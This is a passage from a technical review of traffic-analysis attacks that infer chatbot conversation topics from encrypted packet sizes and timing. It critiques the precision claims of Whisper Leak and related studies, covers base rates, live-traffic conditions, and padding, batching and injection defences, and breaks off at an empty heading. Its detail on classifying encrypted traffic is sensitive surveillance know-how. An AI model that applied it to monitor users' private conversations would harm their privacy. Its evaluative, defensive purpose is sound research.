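The reconstruction doesn't fit every entry. The precision figures of 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10% recall and 2.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on Microsoft's service at 5% recall don't match a whole number of false positives. The researchers may have combined trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had only about two-thirds of the usual data. If each entry is the median of five trials, as in the paper's main results, a precision of 100% would require only three of the five to have no false positives.

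### What zero false positives can establish

Seeing no false positives in a test does not mean that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of getting through n independent comparison traces without one is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 2,343 traces, the upper limit is 0.128%.

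With 10,000 other conversations for each target conversation, that rate would mean 12.8 false alarms per target. Precision could then be as low as 0.4% at 5% recall, 1.5% at 20% recall and 3.8% at 50% recall. On a network with 100 target conversations and a million others, a detector with 20% recall would raise 20 true alarms, and the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,280 false ones.

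An error-free test is weak evidence that a detector's false positive rate is low enough for rare topics. For each false positive rate, the next table gives the chance that a detector would make no errors on 2,343 comparison traces, and its precision at 20% recall when other conversations outnumber those on the target topic 10,000 to 1.

| True false positive rate | Chance of a clean test | Precision |
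|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

A detector with a precision of 17% would pass this test four times out of five, so the test can hardly distinguish it from one with a precision of 95%.

Wang had the same problem and reported only a lower limit for precision whenever a test had fewer than ten false positives. In one example, with four false positives among 80,000 ordinary pages, the plain calculation gives a precision of 90% at 1,000 to 1, but Wang would publish "at least 76%". Wang's method, which uses a slightly different confidence interval from the rule of three, would give "at least 1.2%" for a *Whisper Leak* detector with no false positives and 20% recall.

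Pooling the five trials for each model narrows the range only partly. If none of the five had false positives and every test trace counted as new evidence, there would be about 11,700 comparison traces, and the lower limit at 20% recall would rise from 1.5% to 7%. But if each trial drew its test questions at random, the same question could appear in several trials. The five tests would then contain about 7,900 different questions, and the lower limit would be 5%. Each trial also trained a new classifier, so the pooled figure would describe the average of five classifiers.

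Two other features of the experiment widen the range. First, the researchers had to use the scores of the test traces to find the thresholds for 5% and 20% recall. An observer has to fix a threshold in advance, and its recall on new conversations may be quite different. Second, there were only 20 test phrasings, so a detector with 5% recall could, in the worst case, have caught every recording of one question and none of the other 19.

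The table also uses the best attack architecture for each chatbot. If the researchers chose that architecture by its test score, a cautious correction for nine candidates replaces 3/n with about 5.2/n, and the lower limit at 20% recall falls from 1.5% to 0.9%.

There are also reasons to think the true precision is well above these limits. Eight of the models showed no false positives at 50% recall, and the threshold for 20% recall is stricter, so its false positive rate should be lower still. If the number of comparison traces falls smoothly as scores approach the threshold, extrapolating from those scores could give an estimated rate far below 0.128%. This estimate could be too low, because near misses are scarce in the Quora sample and may score much higher than the pattern of ordinary questions suggests.

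McDonald and Bar Or also argue that the consistency across models suggests a genuine risk, but this consistency is weak evidence about events as rare as one in 100,000. The 17 tests without a false positive can't be pooled to estimate the average false positive rate, because they were singled out for having none. The other 11 models had some at 20% recall. If pooling were valid, the 17 tests would provide nearly 40,000 clean comparison traces. By the rule of three, the average false positive rate would then be at most 0.0075%, and precision at 20% recall would be at least 21%, a considerable improvement. All the tests also drew on the same pool of Quora questions, so a kind of question missing from one was missing from all.

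The researchers' descriptions of these results vary in confidence. The paper's abstract says that for many models "we achieve 100% precision", and its conclusion says the work "demonstrated high-precision detection" at 10,000 to 1. Between them, a caveat about statistical confidence explains that the figures extrapolate from the test set and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". Microsoft's announcement goes further than the paper. It describes an observer who monitors 10,000 random conversations with one target conversation among them, catches 5 to 50% of target conversations, and has "no false alarms". It says this observer could "reliably identify" people who ask about political dissent. The announcement's next paragraph calls the precision figures projections that are "inherently limited by the volume and diversity of our collected data".

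The caveats are correct, but they are hard to reconcile with the claims. A reader who takes "limited" to mean that the true figure might be 90% or 95% would be badly misled, because the data are consistent with any figure down to about 1%. Printing the number of false positives beside each percentage would have made this clear.

### How many comparison traces a precise claim needs

The precision formula and the rule of three together give the size of test that would support a given claim. For precision of at least p, the false positive rate can be no higher than r(1 − p)/(pN). A clean test therefore needs about

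n = 3pN / (r(1 − p))

comparison traces. For 90% precision at 20% recall and 10,000 to 1, the false positive rate must be below about 1 in 450,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1.35 million comparison traces without a single error, or about 580 times as many as each *Whisper Leak* test seems to have had.

| Precision to support, at 10,000 to 1 | 5% recall | 20% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
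| 50% | 600,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 5.4 million | 1.35 million | 540,000 |
| 99% | 59 million | 15 million | 5.9 million |

Lower recall requires a larger test because there are fewer true flags for each false alarm. If the detector makes a few errors, the test must be larger still.

McDonald and Bar Or's larger GPT-4o dataset has about 109,500 comparison traces, most of which the researchers needed for training. If they had tested on all of them and none had been flagged at 20% recall, the result would have supported a precision of 42%.

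Collecting 1.35 million traces is feasible for a well-funded group. McDonald described a rate of 21,716 queries in about a week. At that rate, the job would take one machine 62 weeks, or 62 machines one week. Finding enough varied prompts is also possible. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) reports that two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain roughly a million each, although their users tend to be technical.

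An observer who already has access to a network might prefer to record real conversations as comparison traffic, much as Shadbeh and colleagues did with Tor. This costs less, but the observer cannot use it to confirm a very low false positive rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, 1.35 million real conversations include about 135 target ones, and a detector with 20% recall should flag about 27 of them. Without reading the conversations, the observer cannot tell those 27 true flags from false alarms.

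Cherubin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security*, suggests another way to identify chatbot topics. Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible labels instead of one guess, with a guaranteed limit on how often the set omits the true label. An empty set suggests that the conversation is on none of the monitored topics. In Cherubin's version, the guarantee limits how many target conversations the detector misses, but not how often it assigns a monitored topic to a conversation about something else. Calibrating the method on comparison traces could limit these false alarms instead, but with 2,343 traces, the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee is 1 in 2,344. At 20% recall, and with 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation, a detector with exactly that false-alarm rate would have a precision of 4.5%.

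A second source of information can raise precision more than a better classifier can. In *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles*, Pulls and Dahlberg (2020) simulated an attacker who could also find out whether anyone using Tor had visited a given website at the relevant time. For moderately popular sites, this cut false positives to about one per million classified traces. At that rate, a detector with 20% recall would have a precision of 95% if other conversations outnumbered those on the target topic 10,000 to 1. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since an outsider cannot check whether anybody asked about money laundering at a given time. An observer might still compare a flagged conversation with the websites the person visited just before or after it.

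### How common sensitive subjects are

McDonald and Bar Or chose 10,000 to 1 to represent a rare topic, and they do not derive it from data on what people ask. Recent studies of chatbot use give some idea of the real ratios, at least for broad subjects. The largest, by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist, analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A United Nations University summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, games and role-play at 0.4%, and programming at 4.2%.

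Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have newer figures for health, from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The data cover 202,590 conversations up to February 2026. Health and wellness made up 8.0% in India and 9.2% in Brazil. These appear to be shares of personal conversations, which were 55 to 64% of all conversations, so health would be roughly 4 to 6% of the total. The participants were people who do paid online tasks, and the researchers warn against treating them as typical of their countries.

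The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be right much more often when it flags subjects this common. The table uses shares of messages and shares of conversations interchangeably, which is good enough for a rough comparison.

| Subject | Approximate base rate | Comparison conversations per target conversation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5% | 19 | 83% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 52 | 64% |
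| Games and role-play | 0.4% | 249 | 27% |
| *Whisper Leak*'s rare topic | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The size of the test is also much less of an obstacle for a topic with a base rate of 5%, such as health. A clean test of 2,343 comparison traces supports a precision of at least 89% at 20% recall, and about 2,600 traces would be enough to support 90%. For a rare topic, the same 2,343 traces leave the precision almost completely undetermined.

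However, nobody has measured a detector for health conversations in general. The 90% and 1% are only examples, and both would be harder to achieve for a subject that ranges from chest pain to skin care than for one question about money laundering. The most sensitive subjects within health are also much rarer than health as a whole. If one health conversation in 100 were about abortion, the base rate would be 0.05%, and the example detector's precision would fall from 83% to 4%.

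Usage studies rarely report on subjects that narrow. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's taxonomy puts questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice in the same category, practical guidance. But the donated conversations they collected could provide a first estimate. If one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the collection would contain about 20. If a search found none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 67,500, although the true limit would be looser because the conversations come from only 1,252 people.

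The base rate should also be that of the people being monitored, which can differ greatly from the average. Wang notes that the ratio of ordinary to sensitive visits varies between users. If an investigator monitors only suspected money launderers, and one in 20 of their conversations is about money laundering, precision would be 83%, as in the health example. If an internet provider ran the detector on all its customers, precision would be much closer to that in the bottom row.

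## From the laboratory to live traffic

The precision formula treats a detector's recall and false positive rate as fixed, but researchers measured both on traffic they generated themselves. Live traffic breaks several assumptions behind those experiments, which could lower recall and raise the false positive rate. A higher false positive rate matters most for rare topics. Researchers have measured only some of these effects, often for classifiers that identify something other than the topic.

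### Conversations outside the list

A classifier built for a closed world has to assign every trace to one of the classes it knows. The medical classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained knows ten diseases, so it would assign a conversation about pruning roses to one of the ten. Let a be the accuracy on conversations that belong to the list, and u the share of conversations that do not. The share of correct labels is then

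(1 − u) × a

If a classifier is 92% accurate on the listed topics but nine out of ten conversations are about other topics, only 9.2% of its labels would be correct. A classifier that can leave a conversation unlabeled avoids this problem, but a closed-world test doesn't measure how well it does this.

Open-world tests measure this, but their unfamiliar traffic may not be very varied. Microsoft's researchers, for example, took all the comparison questions for *Whisper Leak* from Quora. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, call traffic a "true open world" when users can visit any page on the web. The equivalent for chatbots would include pasted contracts, computer code, homework in Portuguese and questions about photographs. A money-laundering detector might easily reject most of these, because the answers look nothing like a short legal explanation. But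 some could resemble the target topic in ways that no Quora question did. The measured false positive rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Cherubin's work on conformal prediction includes an open-world test on websites. The classifier trained only on 95 monitored sites, but the test also included visits to unmonitored sites, of which the dataset has 40,716. When allowed to miss the true site more than 1.5% of the time, the method returned fewer than one label on average per visit to an unmonitored site. This is useful, but the false positive rate could still be high. An average of 0.3 labels per visit, for instance, could mean that 30% of visits each raise one false alarm.

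Zhang and colleagues ran three tests to bring their experiment closer to real conditions, using contract clauses and two services based on GPT-4o. The first was the test with 100 clause types of unequal frequency, in which the classifier's top three choices included the correct type for 98% of clauses on the chatbot and 93% on the API. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the text of 2% of the conversations of each type. By the same lenient similarity rule as before, they counted 97.9% of attempts as successful on one service and 87.6% on the other. Reconstruction got worse as types became rarer, but only among the most common 15% of types, which made up 40% of the data.

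Their third test used what they call out-of-distribution samples. They measured how far each clause's meaning was from that of the nearest training clause and treated the most distant 5% as unfamiliar. Reconstruction was worse for these clauses, though average similarity stayed near or above 50%. Every unfamiliar clause still belonged to one of the 100 known types, so this was a closed-world test. They also scored the reconstructed text, not the topic. The test shows how well the method reconstructs unusual clauses, but not how often the classifier would mistake a conversation about something else for a contract clause.

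Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model that reconstructed the text assigned a noticeably lower probability to its own output when the classifier had picked the wrong clause type. They used this to catch errors among the known types. It could also help an observer reject unfamiliar traffic, but nobody has tested whether it exposes conversations on subjects outside the list.

### The same model behind different interfaces

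A classifier also needs training data from the deployment it targets, meaning the combination of model, server and interface. Zhang and colleagues sorted existing applications into seven kinds of deployment and collected traffic from six of them. Web chatbots sent one token per packet, while APIs often grouped several. Models also split words differently, so the same sentence produces a different traffic trace. For example, DeepSeek splits "severability" into tokens of 5 and 7 letters, and GPT splits it into 2, 3 and 7.

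The differences were greatest when the classifier received only token counts. It was then right more than half the time on every DeepSeek and vLLM service. On GPT-4o's API, where the counts hardly varied, it did no better than guessing (11.0% for diseases and 10.1% for clause types).

Zhang and colleagues point out that the result for token counts conflicts with earlier work by Soleimani and colleagues, who had inferred private attributes on ChatGPT. To explain the conflict, they suggest that OpenAI had either added optimisations or deliberately rearranged its packets. This is plausible, but the two studies also inferred different things from different features, so both results could be correct even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

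A small repeatability check supports the view that the services differ. Zhang and colleagues sent some queries twice and compared the traces. DeepSeek's token counts were nearly the same both times. On GPT, a few queries produced a rapid burst of packets that made the token counts impossible to reproduce, although the token lengths usually matched well.

The researchers did not attack the seventh kind of deployment, which includes the official websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These sites already combined batching with padding, and an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The accuracies of around 90% therefore do not apply to people who use those websites.

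McDonald and Bar Or recorded only API traffic, but many people use chatbots through a website or an app, so the results could overstate or understate how much those users' traffic leaks. DeepSeek's website leaked more than its API, while the official ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sites probably leaked less than the corresponding APIs. When a company builds its own chatbot on an API, its server may send tokens to the user one at a time even if the API groups them. An observer near the user then learns more than an observer between the company and the model provider.

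Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier within each deployment, which shows how much each one leaks. They did not test a classifier on a deployment other than the one it was trained on. A classifier trained on traffic from DeepSeek's website and used on traffic from its API, or the reverse, would probably lose most of its accuracy, because traffic with one token per packet contains nothing like a three-token packet.

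### Identifying the model

A server's address often reveals which company runs it, but not always which model is answering. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes several ways the company can be hidden too. Many services share a content-delivery network with unrelated websites. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through a single API, and a relay can offer a provider's API under an unrelated name. An observer who picks the wrong model will apply the wrong classifier, which should mostly lower recall.

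Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether they could identify the model from traffic alone, and how well this worked when conditions changed. In a separate experiment, they identified the kind of task a team of AI agents was working on. None of the results in the table measures how well an eavesdropper can identify a conversation's topic.

| What changed | What the classifier identified | Before | After |
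|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around each prompt | the model, out of 10 | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Temperature of 0.3 | the model, out of 10 | 93.2% | 75.0% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | the model, out of 10 | 93.2% | 88.8% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | the model, out of 10 | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| 20 candidate models instead of 5 | the model | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| A different organisation of the agents | the team's task, out of 10 | 83.0% | 52.0% |

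The researchers reworded the prompts by inserting instructions before and after the original text, without changing what it asked for. Many real applications similarly add hidden instructions to each user's question. The classifier, trained on the original prompts, lost almost 24 points of accuracy but remained far above the 10% expected from guessing.

This could make it harder for an observer to tell what kind of prompt was sent. Suppose the observer first identifies the model and then uses the category classifier for that model, which is right 67.4% of the time. Suppose also that a classifier for the wrong model does no better than guessing among the six categories. If the observer identifies the right model 95.7% of the time, as in the benchmark's main experiment, the overall accuracy is 65%. If that figure drops to 69.5%, the overall accuracy is 52%. The real loss could be greater, since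 the extra instructions might also make the category classifier less accurate.

The experiment with agents used teams of two to five, all running the same small model. In one arrangement, a central planner coordinated the work, and in the other, every agent could communicate with every other. A classifier identified 83% of the tasks when tested on the arrangement it was trained on, but only 52% when tested on the other. Both arrangements used the same ten kinds of task, so the classifier had partly learned how the agents were organised.

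These falls suggest that topic classifiers could also score lower, though perhaps not by the same amount. A topic classifier can use terms that recur across different phrasings, and *Whisper Leak* already tests on phrasings that its classifier had not seen. Researchers could run the same test on topic classifiers by training them on bare questions and testing them on the same questions inside a company's usual instructions.

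### Finding the turns, and following a long chat

A live recording is continuous, so an observer first has to find where each answer begins and ends. Researchers studying website fingerprinting faced the same problem with page loads. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) lists the ability to separate page loads among the assumptions that favour the attacker, and cites evidence that doing so is very hard in real traffic. Cherubin and colleagues note that later work addressed this problem.

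Chatbot traffic should be easier to divide, because a turn usually starts with a packet from the user, followed by a long run of packets to the user. But users can have two chats open at once or stop an answer halfway, and an app may fetch other data over the same connection. Dividing the traffic in the wrong places would mostly lower recall, and would most harm classifiers that are sensitive to shifts in position, such as LightGBM. Nobody has measured this effect for chatbots.

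Live chats also run to many turns, while *Whisper Leak* tests only first questions. A detector trained on first answers would probably miss more of the later ones, because they depend on what came before, but it would have more chances to detect the topic if the user stays on it. It is therefore unknown whether the test overstates or understates how well an eavesdropper would do on live chats.

### Changes over time, on the network and in the software

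A classifier can also go out of date, as Carlini and Nasr's did after about a month. It used only timing, which changes with a service's hardware, software and load. Packet sizes depend mainly on the text and the way the service packages it. A classifier based on sizes should therefore last longer, but it may fail suddenly when the provider changes the model or the packet format.

The published measurements suggest what such a change might look like. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that OpenAI's and Microsoft's GPT-4o models sent about one token per event in the first half of 2025 or a little later. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared that October, found two tokens in 98% of packets from OpenAI's GPT-4o API. The studies used somewhat different models and counting methods, so the difference may not reflect a real change. If it does, a classifier trained on the earlier traffic would have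 had to classify packets with twice as much text as those it was trained on.

An observer can retrain a timing classifier when it stops working, but has to collect new data each time. If each round of collection takes a week, as it did for *Whisper Leak*, and the classifier lasts a month, collection would occupy one machine a quarter of the time for each model and each topic. An internet provider could manage this, but a single successful experiment is not enough to run a surveillance system for a year.

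Zhang and colleagues simulated poor network conditions by deleting some packets at random and swapping the positions of others. The table shows the accuracy of their topic classifier when they did both at the same rate.

| Deployment and subject | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek web chatbot, medical | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek web chatbot, legal | 95.2% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| Chatbot built on GPT, medical | 93.8% | 95.3% | 16.3% |
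| Chatbot built on GPT, legal | 87.7% | 73.3% | 58.6% |

The DeepSeek results barely change, while the GPT results become erratic. With deletions alone, accuracy on medical prompts for the GPT chatbot was 44.3% at a 7% deletion rate but 70.3% at 10%. Deleting more data should not improve accuracy, so some of the variation probably comes from unstable training. The published table also gives identical figures for medical and legal prompts on the vLLM chatbot in every column, which is almost certainly a copying error.

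The simulation does not closely resemble a real network either. When TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, loses a packet, the sender transmits it again, so the main effect is a delay. TCP packets carry visible sequence numbers, which an observer can use to restore their order. Random deletion better models a recording device that cannot keep up with the traffic. Congestion and poor Wi-Fi mostly alter the timing, but the simulation added no delays.

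Zhang and colleagues argue that real noise was already present, because they used live commercial services and saw irregularities in more than 5% of connections. The four DeepSeek and GPT deployments were live commercial services, but they ran the two vLLM deployments themselves. They also say they reconstructed trace information from the API's plaintext output alongside the packet capture. If the token counts came from the plaintext, they were free of the errors an observer would make in estimating them.

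The user's software can alter packets too. Zhang and colleagues found that some platforms add a running token count to each message, and that developers can request extra information about each token's probability. A classifier trained without these fields would be given packet sizes unlike those in its training data. The researchers say that token lengths can still be recovered, and that one of the optional fields reveals more about the text. The extra fields would therefore hurt an observer who didn't notice them, but might help one who adapted.

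### How website fingerprinting fared on live traffic

Research on website fingerprinting reached this point a decade earlier. Juarez and colleagues reported that the first such attack on Tor succeeded only 3% of the time with 775 pages, while later attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with 100 pages. They then asked how much of this success depended on laboratory conditions.

They collected each dataset twice, changing one condition at a time, such as the browser version or the user's location. They trained classifiers on the unchanged data, then tested them on both the unchanged data, as a baseline, and the changed data. For some conditions, accuracy dropped by up to 70%. This design isolates the effect of each condition, and it would be easy to copy for chatbots. Researchers could train on API traffic from one computer in one month, then test on traffic from a phone, a different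 network or the following month.

Juarez and colleagues also examined which pages people visit. Most experiments had used the home pages of popular sites. In a record of browsing by 80 paid volunteers, only about 6% of visits went to the home page of one of the 10,000 most popular sites. Another 68% went to other pages on those sites. The short, self-contained question that starts a new chat is roughly comparable to a home page.

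The traffic a web page produces can change when the page does. Over three days in February, Google's German home page produced two clearly separate groups of trace sizes because the site put up a special drawing for Valentine's Day. Wang and Goldberg (2016) point out more generally, in *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting*, that researchers collect their training and test data together, so their training data is always fresh, while an attacker's may not be.

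Cherubin and colleagues tested an attack on the traffic of real Tor users. An outsider watching a user's connection to Tor cannot tell which site the user is visiting, and so has no correct labels for training a classifier. The researchers got these labels by running an exit relay, the last computer in Tor's chain, where they could observe the name of the website but not who was visiting it. They trained their classifier continuously on these visits. To protect users, they kept only an updated average for each website and discarded the data from individual visits.

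| Number of websites monitored | Accuracy on genuine Tor traffic |
|---|---|
| 5 popular sites | above 95% |
| 25 | below 80% |
| 100 | below 60% |

Cherubin's later paper puts laboratory accuracy at almost 100%, and its own example has 95 sites. For around 100 sites, live accuracy is therefore about 40 points lower than laboratory accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the attacks differ and a live visit can be to any page of a site. But the classifier in the live test trained on real visits, an advantage most attackers lack. Cherubin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on synthetic traffic did significantly worse.

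In *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) presented GTT23, the first dataset of genuine Tor traces, gathered in a large-scale measurement of the network. They argue that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic data despite evidence that it misrepresents real traffic.

Shadbeh and colleagues combined real, unlabelled Tor traffic with their own synthetic visits to the monitored sites. Their false positive rate therefore comes from real users' traffic, but their recall comes from the synthetic visits, so it may be too high.

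### Where the comparison with websites breaks down

Chatbot traffic is in some ways easier to classify than Tor traffic. Tor repackages all data into cells of equal size and hides the destination, whereas an ordinary chatbot connection reveals the size of each message and often the name of the service. The observer also needs to recognise only a few topics on one service, which is closer to monitoring 5 websites than 100. The fall in accuracy on Tor therefore cannot be used to estimate the fall for chatbots.

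Other differences make the topic of a chatbot conversation harder to identify than a website. Visitors to the same page receive much the same data, but the answers to questions about one topic vary. People can also disagree about whether a conversation is about money laundering, whereas a website has a definite name. Tor researchers could monitor a new site by loading it repeatedly, while an observer of chatbots has to guess how strangers will talk about a subject.

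Realistic testing is also harder for outsiders. A chatbot connection has no equivalent of the exit relay, where an independent researcher can learn the correct label without learning who the user is. The provider could match its logs to the traffic, but it would have to analyse private conversations. Volunteers could let researchers record their traffic and label their chats, but the sample would include few chats on a rare topic. The mixed design of Shadbeh and colleagues is easier to adapt, but it cannot confirm a very low false positive rate if some of the unlabelled conversations are on the target topic.

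### Retests since the providers' fixes

McDonald and Bar Or collected all the main results in *Whisper Leak* before the providers changed their services. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while others declined or did not reply. The 28 models include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are no longer the leading products now that newer models have replaced them. The scores are therefore evidence about those services in 2025, and people using the same companies' chatbots at the end of 2026 cannot infer their own risk from them.

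No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated the topic test on current commercial services. Pouryousef and colleagues used open models on their own server, and Cherubin only proposed an experiment on chatbot topics. The lack of a retest does not show that the leak has closed, especially at providers that made no changes.

The gap in the evidence is smaller for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because *Whisper Leak* tested some early ones. On DeepSeek's own service, the attack scored 99.4% against R1 and 98.3% against the company's ordinary chat model. It scored 98.9% against OpenAI's o1-mini and 98.6% against GPT-4o mini. Reasoning made little difference to these scores, which were all close to the maximum. Results may differ on newer services if they hide the intermediate steps or show only a summary, because the observer would then see a long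 pause instead of a stream of tokens.

Agents change the traffic more because they call a model repeatedly, use other software between calls, and may work for a long time on one request. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) argues that earlier methods do not generalise to such systems. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, it instead identifies which agents a person uses and what they are doing, and infers personal attributes from this over time. In their own experiment, Pouryousef and colleagues could identify the task of a team of agents from a single agent's traffic 66.5% of the time when all agents communicated with one another, and 78.0% when a planner coordinated them. A task category such as contract analysis is much broader than a topic such as money laundering.

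A new test could also use real people's questions. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) uses the public chat collections WildChat and LMSYS to study a different leak, the information a system reveals when it chooses which model should handle a request. The study compares sensitive requests with others of similar length, so that length alone cannot explain a difference, and repeats the analysis on held-out data. Because people often submit the same prompt, it also separately checks requests that do not seem to have appeared in the earlier data. On WildChat, it calculates uncertainty by resampling each user's requests as a group, because one person's requests tend to be alike.

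Traffic researchers could send the same logged prompts to a current service and record the answers. The wording, the mix of subjects and the prompts that are close to the target topic but not about it would then come from real users, and the researchers would know the correct label for each trace. They would still be using their own software and network, so they would also need to vary these one at a time, as Juarez and colleagues did.

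## Measuring whether a defence works

Several providers have changed how they stream answers since researchers published these attacks. To find out whether a change protects users, researchers have to repeat the topic test on the altered traffic. The result depends on the same choices as the original score, and on how the researchers compare traffic with and without the defence.

### What padding, batching and injection hide

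McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, each of which hides a different part of the trace.

| Defence | What it hides | What stays visible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | the length of each token | the number and timing of packets | extra data in every packet |
| Token batching | single token lengths and the gaps between them | the total length of each batch | text appears in jumps |
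| Packet injection | which packets carry text | roughly how long the answer takes | two to three times the traffic |

Cloudflare, a company that runs AI models and relays traffic to other providers, began padding in March 2024. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* includes a sample of the padded stream, in which each message contains a token and an extra field of random length.

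| Token, with the space before it | Characters | Padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| portugal | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| is | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| a | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| southern | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| European | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The packet for "a" is now larger than the one for "southern", so an observer can no longer infer the length of a single token from its packet. If the padding is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 36 characters, its standard deviation is about 10.7 characters, which is much larger than the length of most tokens. The average token length is harder to hide, because over an answer of 300 tokens, an observer who subtracts the average padding can estimate it to within about 0.6 characters (10.7/√300). Padding of this size would make packets of about 95 bytes, the size in Cloudflare's unpadded example, roughly a quarter larger.

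Batching adds delay instead of extra data. The ten models that Pouryousef and colleagues ran had median gaps of about 19 to 52 milliseconds between response packets. If each packet held one token, batches of five tokens would arrive every 0.1 to 0.26 seconds. In the extreme case, the service sends the whole answer at once, and the observer learns only its total length and how long it took.

Injection adds dummy packets at random moments without slowing the text. It works only if the observer cannot tell the dummies from the real packets. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would hide more than any of the three defences, but McDonald and Bar Or preferred injection because a constant rate delays the text.

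### Conditions for a fair test

Researchers have to retrain the classifier on defended traffic, because an observer who notices that a service has started padding can subscribe to it and record new training data. A classifier trained only on unpadded packets might fail on padded ones simply because the sizes have changed, which would make almost any defence look good. Pouryousef and colleagues' test of "lightweight countermeasures" has this weakness. Adding instructions around each prompt made the model harder to recognise, but the classifier had been trained on the original prompts, and an observer who retrained it might recover much of the lost accuracy.

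Researchers should record traffic with and without the defence over the same period, interleaving the queries, or they could mistake a change in the service for an effect of the defence. Both datasets must have the same ratio of target to comparison traces, because the AUPRC depends on it.

Finally, evaluators should report recall at a fixed low false positive rate alongside the AUPRC. An observer looking for a rare topic uses only the strictest thresholds, and the AUPRC can change substantially even when recall at those thresholds stays the same.

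Scoring a classifier that uses only timing, on the same traffic, shows how well an eavesdropper could still do if padding hid sizes completely. Pouryousef and colleagues ran a similar check on teams of AI agents by removing every feature based on packet sizes or byte counts. Their classifier still identified the team's task 54.0% or 58.7% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised, compared with about 85% with all features and 10% for guessing. Padding alone would therefore probably not hide what such a team is doing.

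### Whisper Leak's three results

McDonald and Bar Or use the results for GPT-4o mini to summarise their tests of the defences. They chose this model because it was highly exposed and hard to defend. Each score is the AUPRC of a classifier that uses both packet sizes and times.

| Defence | Host | How they tested it | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | live traffic, collected in parallel | 97.5% | 92.9% |
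| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | simulated on recorded traces | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | simulated on recorded traces | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding test meets two of the conditions, because the researchers collected both kinds of traffic in parallel and evidently trained on each. But they used only LightGBM, which was rarely the best of the three classifiers in the main experiment. A classifier that handles noisy sequences better might have lost less performance with padding.

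Simulation lets researchers test an attack with and without a defence on exactly the same answers, but a simulated defence can be more regular than a real one. McDonald and Bar Or report that batches of five removed most of the risk in most of the models they tested. Yet the attack still scored about 99% in the main experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message. The simulation put exactly five packets in each batch, whereas a real service may vary the number, and that variation can carry information about the text.

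The injection results depend heavily on the model. They also start from traffic in which the researchers had already merged packets that arrived within 5 milliseconds of each other. The table gives scores from packet sizes alone. Its first column shows the range across the three classifiers in the main experiment, before any merging.

| Model and host | Main experiment | After merging | After merging and injection |
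|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Microsoft) | 95.5–99.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 97.5–99.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 96.0–100.0% | 95.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 97.8–98.6% | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 76.2–81.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

For DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, merging alone seems to have removed at least 7 points. A provider that injected dummy packets without merging the real ones might get less protection than the last column suggests.

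Zhang and colleagues also simulated injection, by inserting copies of existing packets at random positions, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They report that accuracy fell by an average of only 2% across four injection rates, from 1% to 20% dummy packets. At the 20% rate alone, mean accuracy across their six tests was about 10 points lower than without the defence, almost entirely because accuracy in one test fell to 30%. At a rate of 100%, accuracy in all six tests fell to between 12% and 39%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

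McDonald and Bar Or's simulation added about two dummy packets per real packet, and the attack still scored 93.3%. The studies used different tasks and measures, but the gap is wide enough that the low accuracies may reflect either good protection or a badly trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues do not mention retraining in their account of the simulation.

### One service, two undefended scores

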